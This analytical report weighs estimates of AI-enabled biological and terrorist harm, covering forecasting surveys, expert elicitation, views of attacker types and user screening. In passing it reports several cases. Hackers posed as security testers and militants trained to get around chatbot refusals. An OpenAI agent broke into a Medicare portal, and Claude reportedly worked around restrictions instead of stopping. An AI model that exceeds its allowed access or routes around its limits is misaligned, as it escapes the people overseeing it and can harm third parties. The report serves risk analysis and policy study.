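The product of the central values can be higher than the simulated median because some of those values are closer to averages than to medians. For example, the central value for STEM graduates' laboratory success is 1 percent, with an interval from 0.1 to 4 percent. If the distribution has the shape Righetti usually assumes, with a long tail of high values, its median is about 0.6 percent.

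Adding up groups has the opposite effect. Suppose two groups are each equally likely to make 1, 10 or 100 releases in 10,000 years. Each group's median is 10, so the two medians sum to 20. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 11, 11, 20, 101, 101, 110, 110 and 200, so the median total is 101, because a high value from either group is enough to make the total high. In Righetti's model the two effects partly cancel, so the gap is small.

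The gap is larger for deaths. Multiplying 0.16 percent by 2.5 million gives 4,000 deaths a year, while the simulated median without AI is 2,000, with a 90 percent interval from 146 to 35,000. With AI, the median is 14,000, with an interval from about 1,200 to 305,000. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. But expected harm is an average, which gives more weight to the worst cases than a median does. If the results follow the same long-tailed shape as the inputs, the averages are about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. A government that wants to compare expected deaths with the cost of prevention should use the averages, even though they depend most on extreme values that nobody can check.

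### How much depends on more people trying

The doubled rate of trying is an assumption, and no laboratory trial can test it. Leaving it out shows how much it matters:

| | Releases per 10,000 years | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 79 | 0.16% |
| AI improves laboratory success only | 341 | 0.68% |
| AI also doubles attempts by non-biologists | 564 | 1.13% |

A little under half of the increase comes from the extra attempts. If attempts by non-biologists rose fivefold instead, the yearly chance would be about 2.5 percent. Righetti draws the same lesson from his own simulations. If laboratory success rises to 10 percent for STEM graduates alone, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If only their rate of trying rises, to one per million, the median stays below 33,000. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000.

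The model may also overstate AI's effect when it applies the trial's results to would-be attackers. Trial participants are paid to stay, while Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers last three months. If AI adds 10 percentage points for those who last and nothing for those who quit, laboratory success for STEM graduates rises to about 4 percent instead of 11, and the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.7 percent. But a helpful AI model might persuade more people to keep going.

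The increase from AI is easier to defend as a ratio than as an absolute amount. The chance of escalation and the number of deaths are the same in the scenarios with and without AI, so errors in them cancel in the ratio. If everyone's rate of trying were ten times lower, both results would fall tenfold and AI would still multiply the risk by seven. But the ratio depends on how the groups' rates of trying compare. If biologists were no more inclined to try than STEM graduates, it would rise from seven to 17, because more of the risk would come from the people AI helps most.

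The model leaves out some dangers, such as larger groups, states and non-contagious weapons like anthrax. A second AI scenario adds the discovery of more dangerous viruses and raises the yearly chance to 1.3 percent and the median to 52,000 deaths.

### What the reviewers thought

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed a draft and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate of the yearly chance was 0.1 percent without AI and 0.6 percent with it (interval 0.1 to 3.3 percent). Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The experts alone estimated a smaller proportional increase, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

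The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which tends to pull answers towards his. Even so, some of them gave ranges for the same input that didn't overlap. The match between the middle of the group's estimates and Righetti's shows that he isn't an outlier, but the whole group could still be wrong.

### Two surveys of forecasters

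In a larger survey, participants estimated the final probability directly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters gave the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

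Most of the respondents did not expect that to happen until after 2030. The institute then worked with the research group SecureBio to give the test to virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, also reports a more encouraging result. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4 percent if developers also had strong safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

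Righetti's model is not independent of this survey. He used its answers for several of his inputs, and the institute recommended his superforecaster reviewers because they had done well in the survey.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports on a second survey. Part of this survey could be checked, which was a great advantage over the first. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

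| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual results and virologists did worst, with biosecurity experts in between. But the virologists mainly misjudged novices rather than AI. They expected almost five times as many people to succeed with the internet alone as actually did, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Their median forecast was 10 percentage points higher with AI than with the internet alone, compared with eight points for the superforecasters, so the two groups expected about the same benefit from AI.

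One trial and 17 virologists are not enough to show that superforecasters are better judges of biological risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters and experts on 38 questions from its 2022 tournament and found that they did about equally well.

AI passed a written virology test sooner than forecasters in the two surveys expected, but it helped less with laboratory work than they had predicted. Anyone who converts test scores into risk has to judge how closely those scores track practical help, and these forecasters apparently expected a closer link than there was.

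Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Most changed their estimates little or not at all, and nine raised them. The range of estimates narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence can build consensus, although people also move towards the group when they see others' answers.

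The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and still only 5 percent of the control group, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A fivefold improvement in the laboratory would thus roughly double the risk, whereas in Righetti's model a 10-point improvement multiplies it by seven. The results differ partly because the surveys ask about every outbreak that people cause, including laboratory accidents, which helping novices would hardly affect. But the forecasters' increase is also smaller in absolute terms, at 0.4 percentage points against Righetti's 0.9, and closer to his reviewers' 0.5.

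### Do the forecasts fit together?

In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent overall and at 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. Someone who holds both views can give AI at most a 20 percent chance of matching them in time, because 20 percent of 1.5 percent already accounts for the full 0.3 percent. AI had matched them by April 2025. The second survey began after that, but its median was again 0.3 percent, rather than near the 1.5 percent that the first survey might lead one to expect.

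Different people answered the two surveys, so the estimates could differ without anyone contradicting themselves. The second group included a larger share of superforecasters. Its question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but that should have raised the estimates. Developers had also begun to add safeguards, and the first group thought that safeguards and DNA screening together would reduce the risk to 0.4 percent.

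Another possibility is that people answer a conditional question by imagining a whole world in which the condition holds. An expert who thought AI would match virologists only in the 2030s may have pictured a model that was also much better at everything else an attacker needs. When a model passed the test years earlier than expected and little else seemed to have changed, passing suggested less risk. If so, a developer shouldn't treat the 1.5 percent as the effect of passing the test.

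The surveys agree much more closely about practical ability. In the first, forecasters put the risk at 1.25 percent if half of non-experts were enabled to make influenza. In the second, they put it at 1.3 percent if half of the participants in a trial completed the core tasks. The tasks differ, and the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that forecasters are more consistent about what laboratory success would mean for the risk than about what a test score would mean.

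### Elicitation and simulation

Such estimates are less arbitrary if experts follow a set procedure, known as expert elicitation. In the version Murray and colleagues use, experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group, and revise them privately before the organisers combine the results. For each number, an expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a probability that the true value lies within the range. Asking for the extremes helps to reduce overconfidence.

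To account for AI, the organisers ask experts to estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal gang could write a certain kind of malware using a model that can solve a particular test problem but nothing harder. Repeating the question for about five problems of increasing difficulty produces a curve, which analysts can use to estimate the chance for a new model.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the answers. In each round, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and calculates the risk. After many thousands of rounds, the middle result is the median, and the range that remains after dropping the lowest and highest 5 percent of results is a 90 percent interval. Each round uses only one expert because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. If the computer mixed experts' answers within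 a round, the pessimism and optimism would tend to average out and the interval would be too narrow.

Murray and colleagues sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert, but falsified three of them, and the reasons for those three, to see whether reviewers were paying attention. The expert objected to all three. This is a good sign, though it comes from one person and a field with plenty of data.

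The procedure has two weaknesses that matter for biology. Its ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so the simulation probably understates the risk from rare catastrophes, which Murray and colleagues think analysts should model separately. The procedure also doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, and that link accounts for nearly half of the increase from AI in Righetti's model.

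It also takes a lot of expert time, up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. Murray and colleagues have tried replacing the experts with language models playing different experts. The results closely matched those of one of two human groups, but this doesn't show which group was right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about such risk models, lists comparing such estimates with real outcomes as a key unresolved problem. The participants also left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI capability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

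### Why there is no numerical threshold for biology

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to use this approach to define a common danger threshold for all AI developers, but found the data on biology too thin for a defensible number. In cybersecurity, analysts can correct a poor estimate when new incident reports come in. Sophisticated biological attacks, however, have almost never been attempted, nobody has observed the whole sequence succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can make more careful estimates with a better procedure, but they can't check them against attacks that have never happened.

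The historical record rules out very high estimates, as Murray and colleagues point out, but not the ones under discussion. Even at 1.4 percent a year, the top of Righetti's interval for the world without AI, the chance of going 50 years without such an epidemic is about 50 percent.

Anterola and colleagues also looked for a test that could substitute for the missing data. It would have to cover the whole path to an attack, be hard enough that the best models don't already score near the maximum, and be trusted by researchers outside the company that uses it. They found none that met all three conditions. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole path, but the company runs them itself and outsiders can't repeat them.

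A simple chain of probabilities will understate the risk of attack if it includes only one route past each step, because a second route helps an attacker in the same way as a second try. Experts disagree about how many steps have real alternatives.

Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a possible threshold for use once somebody has collected the estimates. A model would cross it if, in at least a tenth of the simulations, AI raised an attacker's chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two. The improvement would have to come at the practical steps that now stop most attackers, because AI already helps so much with finding information that more help there might change little. Greater uncertainty makes a model more likely to cross the threshold, so a developer can't avoid safeguards by leaving the evidence vague.

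### False precision and implied numbers

Critics can fairly question the value of putting a number on something so uncertain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing research and found it immature, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. Using such evidence in a simulation doesn't make the evidence better. A figure like 1.05 percent looks like a measurement, but its interval runs from 0.15 to 12.75 percent, and people who repeat the figure may well leave out the interval.

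The usual reply is that decisions imply numbers anyway. A developer that releases a model without safeguards is acting as if the added harm were too small to justify them, whether or not anyone has written that comparison down. Stating the numbers lets others see which assumption they disagree with. Two experts who both call the risk "significant" may not notice that one thinks 1 percent of STEM graduates could make a virus and the other thinks 20 percent could.

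Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast can be proved wrong, whereas a word like "significantly" is hard to refute. In biology, a decade of outcomes is unlikely to refute an estimated yearly risk of 1 percent, but some inputs to that estimate can be tested, including laboratory success and some of the practical obstacles. For example, the forecast that 27 percent of novices would succeed with AI was clearly wrong, and everyone could learn from it. Righetti thinks the rate of attempts will be harder to estimate, although government agencies with secret records may be able to narrow the range.

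How much precision a decision needs depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and prevents half of the deaths that AI would otherwise add. At $8.75 million per life, the US government figure that Righetti uses, the safeguard is worth the money if AI adds more than about 230 expected deaths a year. The medians differ by 12,000 deaths in Righetti's estimate, 6,000 in his reviewers' estimate and 2,000 in the estimate of the experts among those reviewers. All three differences are far above 230, so anyone who accepts the scenario can support the safeguard without settling which estimate is right.

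If the safeguard cost $50 billion a year, perhaps because it blocked valuable medical research, it would be justified only if AI added more than 11,400 deaths. Righetti's median estimates are just above that threshold and his reviewers' are below it, while the average from his simulation, around 50,000 added deaths, is far above it. A decision this close would depend on how often people attempt attacks, how likely and deadly the worst cases are, and the choice between the median and the average, none of which the simulation can settle.

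## Choosing which attackers to worry about

Estimates of how many deaths AI could add through biological attacks run from 2,000 to 12,000 a year, but they are all for the same kind of attacker, a lone person or tiny group making a virus. Choosing a different attacker can matter more than narrowing that range. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and bombs. If they kill 5,000 a year and AI advice makes their attacks 5 percent deadlier, that adds 250 deaths a year, which even a perfect estimate of the biological risk would leave out. A filter that blocks questions about viruses would prevent none of those deaths.

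### The case that the danger is overstated

In May 2026, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, argued in CTC Sentinel that analysts often overstate the risk of terrorists using generative AI. Their argument has four premises.

Glazzard and colleagues begin with the tools terrorists choose. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed its bombs with the Memopark, a cheap Swiss gadget that reminded motorists when their parking ran out. More recent attackers have used pressure cookers, knives and vehicles. The researchers conclude that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get, and rarely experiment with cutting-edge science or technology. They draw on two published checklists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested either against data.

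They argue that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without giving them new abilities. A chatbot can speed up propaganda or research on a target, but nobody has shown a workable path from a chatbot's answer to a new kind of weapon. Many terrorists also operate where few people are online, such as Chad, where 13 percent of the population used the internet in 2025.

The third premise is that similar warnings have been wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair told Parliament that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction together threatened the British way of life. In 2009 Barack Obama warned that terrorists might attack with a few keystrokes. Yet nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

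Finally, Glazzard and colleagues think that talk of AI terrorism could reinforce itself. They take this idea from Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind. When somebody describes a danger vividly, others repeat it, and people with no information of their own take the repetition as evidence. Some doubters keep quiet to avoid looking careless. Each step makes the danger more familiar and so more believable, even if nobody has learned anything new about it.

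Glazzard and colleagues want governments to spend less of their limited money and attention on hypothetical AI-enabled terrorism, though they don't claim that terrorists will avoid AI. They suggest that cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals may deserve more of both.

### Testing the premises

Adam Hadley, who directs the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, agrees with nearly all the reasoning about cheap, simple tools but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), he points out that an open-weight model without safeguards is itself cheap, simple and adaptable, and that no company can see what people ask it.

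A tool can also spread quickly once it becomes cheap. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, according to figures cited by Kempkey and colleagues. The 2020 figure would have been a poor guide to how much cartels would use drones two years later.

But some weapons remain hard to build even with a chatbot's help. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. It explains that most groups keep to methods that work because a failed experiment can expose a whole network. Such a group will probably ask a chatbot how to build a better bomb long before it asks how to make a virus. The premise that terrorists prefer simple tools therefore helps predict which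 weapons they will choose, but it gives no reason to expect them to avoid AI.

The premise about actual use has held up less well. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reported that Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, had said that without further evidence of use in practice, the threat was theoretical. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published such evidence, from 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram.

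HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's main factions had set up AI units behind the front line. Fighters sent questions to the units, which put them to commercial chatbots and sent back the answers. The fighters asked about captured weapons, explosives, tactics and what had gone wrong in earlier attacks. Foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train commanders, including in how to get around chatbots' refusals. The units also weaken the point about internet access, since a few connected laptops can serve a whole faction.

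The study shows that an organised group thought AI worth the trouble of training, subscriptions and specialist staff. The group still used it only for conventional attacks, as a preference for simple weapons would predict. The study doesn't measure how much AI improved those attacks, or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. One former fighter recalled sending 200 men into an attack and losing 60, then learning from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. The group might have learned this from its losses alone. It is also unclear which models most of the accounts describe, because Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews mainly to 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) puts them in 2025 and 2026.

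Of the two false alarms, cyberterrorism is the closer comparison to AI misuse. The central mistake about Iraq was the belief that its government had stockpiles of banned weapons, which provides little evidence about what terrorists can do with a new tool. Jacobsen (2022), in *Cyberterrorism*, gives several reasons why cyberterrorism had not happened, including that destructive cyberattacks are harder to carry out and less certain to cause harm than bombings, and that they rarely produce spectacular pictures. AI could make the attacks easier, but it would do little to make their effects look frightening on television. Terrorists may therefore still neglect cyberattacks even if the technical obstacle disappears.

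Two false alarms are also a small sample. If half of all warnings about terrorists and new technology were justified, two chosen at random would still both be false a quarter of the time. These two were not chosen at random, because people who think a warning is exaggerated tend to look for earlier exaggerations. Glazzard and colleagues themselves credit researchers who correctly warned that terrorists would livestream their attacks.

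An availability cascade can spread a belief without evidence, but the belief may still be true. Kuran and Sunstein allow that campaigns to publicise a danger sometimes benefit society. Reassuring claims can also spread by repetition. Forecasters can check the evidence for a claim by tracing it back and counting the independent sources. For example, many articles repeated the Lugar survey's figures on weapons of mass destruction, but they added no evidence beyond the original 85 replies.

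### A different attacker

Brent and McKelvey reach almost the opposite view of biological weapons, because they think developers rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main historical example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who made his own explosives for an attack in 2011 without formal expertise. They draw on this case, and on past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, to list the elements of a difficult technical project, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. They argue that a language model can put each element into words.

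They then questioned three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can succeed at a difficult task, but not how often this happens. Nobody knows how many others tried something similar and gave up. Explosives also differ from viruses, and accurate instructions don't guarantee success in the lab, as most of the novices in the Active Site trial found. But the models Brent and McKelvey questioned are now two years old, so the quality of a model's advice is unlikely to hold an attacker back today.

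Much of the disagreement arises because the writers are considering different attackers. Glazzard and colleagues mostly describe terrorist movements, while Brent and McKelvey consider a determined individual. CSIS explains why movements and individuals may want different things. Even the Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect, and most groups use violence for a political purpose that an epidemic would not serve. Apocalyptic cults have no such supporters to protect, and neither do the people the FBI now calls nihilistic violent extremists, who want society to collapse.

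If 99 of 100 groups would never release a virus, analysts learn nothing about the risk from the remaining group by studying those 99 more closely. The record of ordinary terrorism is a good reference class for bombings but a poor one for attempts to cause an epidemic.

### Novices, experts, criminals and states

Analysts usually consider at least four kinds of attacker, and AI helps each in a different way:

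| Attacker | What AI adds | How many there are | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Knowledge, planning and encouragement | Hundreds of millions have the means, very few the intent | Real plots with conventional weapons, laboratory trials with volunteers |
| Trained expert | Time, and help outside the person's own speciality | About 150,000 biology PhDs with the means, by Righetti's count | A few past attackers, planning exercises |
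| Criminal group | Speed and scale | No reliable count | Many real cases of hacking and fraud |
| State | Speed and scale for staff who are already skilled | Fewer than 200 governments | Known cyber operations, little public evidence on weapons programmes |

The evidence about lone novices is strongest for ordinary weapons. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted in terrorism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't show how many of those people would have died without AI. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers only modestly more competent, because it can't remove the stress and inexperience that make many attacks fail.

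Criminals are well ahead of extremists in using AI, according to GNET (2026), an academic network that studies extremism and technology. It describes a small group of relatively unskilled hackers with no state backing who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. They got past the models' safeguards by posing as security testers. But a gang that wants money has little reason to start an epidemic, which it can't sell and which might infect its own members. So skill is a poor guide to which criminals might cause a catastrophe.

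States have the most skill and money, and also the most to lose. CSIS expects sponsors such as Iran to use AI mainly to give allied groups limited support, such as propaganda and cyber disruption. These sponsors want to avoid open conflict with stronger enemies, and they can't be sure what an armed group would do with advanced tools. A state can also run models on its own computers, so an AI company's filters constrain a government less than any other attacker in the table.

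The four categories leave out Boko Haram, which is not a lone actor, an ordinary criminal gang or a state. Unlike a lone novice, it had fighters, safe territory and people who could put advice into practice the next day. Kempkey and colleagues argue that people learn skills in war zones that chatbots can't teach, such as how to use a weapon while an enemy is trying to stop them. A company that tests its model only on isolated beginners will miss what happens when a group that already has those skills gets the rest of what it needs from AI.

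### Whether experts or novices come first

Some biosecurity researchers think evaluators pay too much attention to novices. An expert knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and may already have a laboratory, so a better model should help the expert first. By the time a trial shows that novices can complete the work, experts may have been getting useful help for years. Some past attackers were also trained. Members with graduate degrees led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a senior researcher at a US Army laboratory.

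One argument for worrying about novices is that there are far more of them than experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions if they could. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology doctorates. Novices outnumber experts 1,500 to one, so each expert would have to be 1,500 times as dangerous as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk.

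Righetti's figures for laboratory skill, practical success and willingness to attack allow a rough comparison. This table applies his figures for biologists, and for people with neither a biology doctorate nor a science degree, to the American example:

| | Without AI | In Righetti's AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally willing to attack | Novices 3 times as dangerous as biologists | Novices 15 times as dangerous |
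| Biologists 30 times as willing without AI and 15 times with it, as Righetti assumes | Biologists 10 times as dangerous as novices | Both equally dangerous |

AI shifts the balance fivefold in the first row and tenfold in the second, where Righetti assumes that it would also double the rate at which novices try. The comparison overstates the danger from novices, because it includes every American, as if all could afford a laboratory. AI still shifts the risk towards novices in both rows, but the assumption about willingness, which no laboratory trial can test, changes the result more than AI does. If biologists are much likelier than others to consider such an attack, experts are the main danger now and novices catch up later. If everyone is equally willing, novices are already the larger danger.

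The argument about timing holds in either case. A trial that finds no benefit for novices doesn't show that a model is safe in an expert's hands. Experts are hard to compare with one another because a postdoctoral researcher and a professor with twenty years' experience start from very different levels. To measure how much the model helps each person, researchers could give each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and vary the order.

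People between the two extremes may matter most. A science graduate with some laboratory experience might lack only one or two skills, such as using specialised design software. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could choose biological software and begin to operate it. It is still unknown whether the agents can design anything dangerous with it. Brent and McKelvey argue in an earlier version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), that existing tests overlook the help AI gives to both skilled people and beginners.

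### The complaint about ordinary attacks

Glazzard and colleagues think people worry too much about terrorists using AI, but Nathan Heath, an AI safety executive who has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks AI companies and regulators worry too little. In *Closing the Gap* (2026), he finds that none of the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a separate danger. OpenAI's mentions terrorists only as possible users of unconventional weapons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but doesn't list terrorist use separately. Terrorists' use of AI to recruit or to plan conventional attacks can therefore go without formal assessment.

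The companies forbid terrorist use in their terms of service, and some test for it. But a usage policy has less force than a capability threshold, which can delay a model's release.

Hadley's organisation has tried to measure the gap. It put simple requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, without follow-up questions or tricks, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Hadley reports that about a third of the answers gave more useful help than a web search. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or planning with AI agents. When testers presented the same requests as research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. Graders judged only the text, so the test measures what help is available, not how much it would improve anyone's performance.

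In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies compares pairs of past attacks to estimate what better planning could do. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people, while the Oklahoma City bombers killed 168. Attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino and 130 in Paris. Brobst attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI might improve. The comparisons probably overstate how much AI could add, because the Oklahoma City bombers also had military training, and the Paris attackers had a larger team and an organisation behind them.

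Brobst wants companies to give conventional attacks about the same importance as unconventional ones. This is justified only under some assumptions. If conventional attacks kill 5,000 people a year, AI would have to make them 40 percent deadlier to add 2,000 deaths, the lowest estimate for biological attacks. Anyone who accepts that estimate has good reason to put viruses first. But the estimate depends on a guess about how many people would try. If attempts are ten times rarer, the 2,000 deaths become 200, and a 5 percent rise in deaths from conventional attacks would kill more people.

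The appropriate safeguards also differ. A company can block detailed questions about dangerous viruses while inconveniencing relatively few customers. Brobst's proposal to restrict the translation of weapons manuals would be harder to apply, because soldiers, historians and journalists also request these translations.

### The one percent doctrine

Some officials have tried to settle such choices by preparing for the worst case. In November 2001 US Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. He argued that the government had to respond to even a 1 percent chance of this as though it were certain. The journalist Ron Suskind called this the one percent doctrine in a 2006 book of that name.

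The doctrine is simple to apply to one threat but fails when there are several. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. The first would stop an attack that has a 1 percent chance of happening and would kill 100,000 people, so it saves 1,000 lives on average. The second would certainly save 5,000. An official who treats the attack as certain will choose the first and, on average, save a fifth as many lives. If a red cell produces a hundred plots, each with a 1 percent chance of happening, an official following the doctrine must treat them all as certain and cannot rank them by likelihood.

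Precautions can also do harm. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What?* that nobody can take precautions against everything, because each precaution creates other hazards. People overlook this when one danger is much more vivid than the rest. The invasion of Iraq was partly a precaution against terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction, and it led to years of war.

Glazzard and colleagues would take money from AI-enabled terrorism because of the opportunity cost, meaning what the same money or time could have achieved elsewhere. Hadley uses the same argument to take money from scenarios in which AI escapes human control and spend more on terrorists' present use of AI. Attention is scarce, as both argue, but deciding which danger deserves it still requires comparing how much harm each measure would prevent.

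CSIS expects only gradual changes in terrorism but adds that "small probabilities combined with catastrophic consequences justify sustained vigilance." This argument doesn't require treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty, as the one percent doctrine does. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths is an expected 10,000 deaths, which is already a great many.

The same reasoning applies to a sceptic who may be wrong. If a reader gives Righetti's estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year only a 10 percent chance of being right, and otherwise expects AI to add none, the reader should still expect an average of 1,200 added deaths a year. That justifies the $1 billion safeguard considered earlier, which was worth its cost above about 230 deaths, but not the $50 billion one, which needed 11,400. Large stakes can justify a cheap precaution even for a sceptic, but the probability has to come from evidence,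 because otherwise anyone could win the argument by imagining a higher death toll.

### Harm without a hostile user

In HSToday, Michael Varga describes violence against the AI industry, a danger that doesn't involve misusing AI. Somebody reportedly shot at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor after a vote on a data centre and left a message opposing such centres. In San Francisco, a man allegedly attacked OpenAI's chief executive with a petrol bomb. Varga cautions that these cases don't prove there is an organised movement. A counterterrorism analyst would recognise a hostile person with a grievance, but an AI company that looks only for dangerous requests to its model might not notice that person.

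AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can cause the reverse problem, a breach with no hostile person behind it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

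No person intended harm or was trying to break in here, so a threat score of capability times intent would be zero and an uplift study would miss the danger. Screening users for bad intentions would find only someone with an ordinary task. The useful questions are which systems the agent can reach, who is watching it and how quickly they can stop it.

Safety engineers ask similar questions about machinery, but their usual methods fit AI agents imperfectly. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Unlike a machine, an agent that is still trying to finish its task may look for another route when one is blocked. An event tree with fixed probabilities would then understate the risk, for the same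 reason that it does with terrorists.

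## Screening users for rare attackers

The most serious forecasts of biological harm from AI all involve a hostile user, so AI companies try to spot dangerous people among their customers. Counterterrorism agencies have tried for decades to do the same among air passengers, prisoners and schoolchildren. When nearly everyone screened is harmless, even an excellent detector is wrong about most of the people it flags.

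### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an AI service has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning mass harm. A detector catches 95 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else:

- planners flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- harmless people flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

In this example, only about one flag in 1,050 is correct, so 99.9 percent of flags are wrong. People easily mistake "wrong about 0.1 percent of harmless people" for "0.1 percent of flags are wrong", an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

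A second check on the flagged people can help enormously, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first:

| | Planners still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Second check, equally accurate and independent | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Second check, independent but weaker (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 86 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
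| Second check, equally accurate, but half of the first check's false alarms always fool it | 90 | 50,050 | 0.2% |

The last row describes a real danger for AI companies. A filter may flag a novelist's chat about a poisoner, and a second AI model that reads the same chat may flag it too. An independent check needs other evidence, such as whether the user works for a publisher or has been buying chemicals. Each extra check also wrongly clears a few people who are planning attacks.

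The error rate also depends on what the detector examines. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, a user who has 500 harmless conversations in a year has a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm that year, assuming the errors are independent.

### Tools for assessing one person

Psychologists and police officers have tools for judging whether a particular person might turn to extremist violence. The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) lists eight warning behaviours, such as telling somebody else about a plan, and ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance. The Extremism Risk Guidance (ERG22+), which the prison service in England and Wales published in 2011, has 22 factors.

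Both tools use structured professional judgement, in which the assessor works through a fixed list of factors but decides what they mean for this person. An actuarial scale instead converts such factors into a score by a fixed rule. Many researchers distrust these scales for terrorism because there are too few attackers to derive the rule from.

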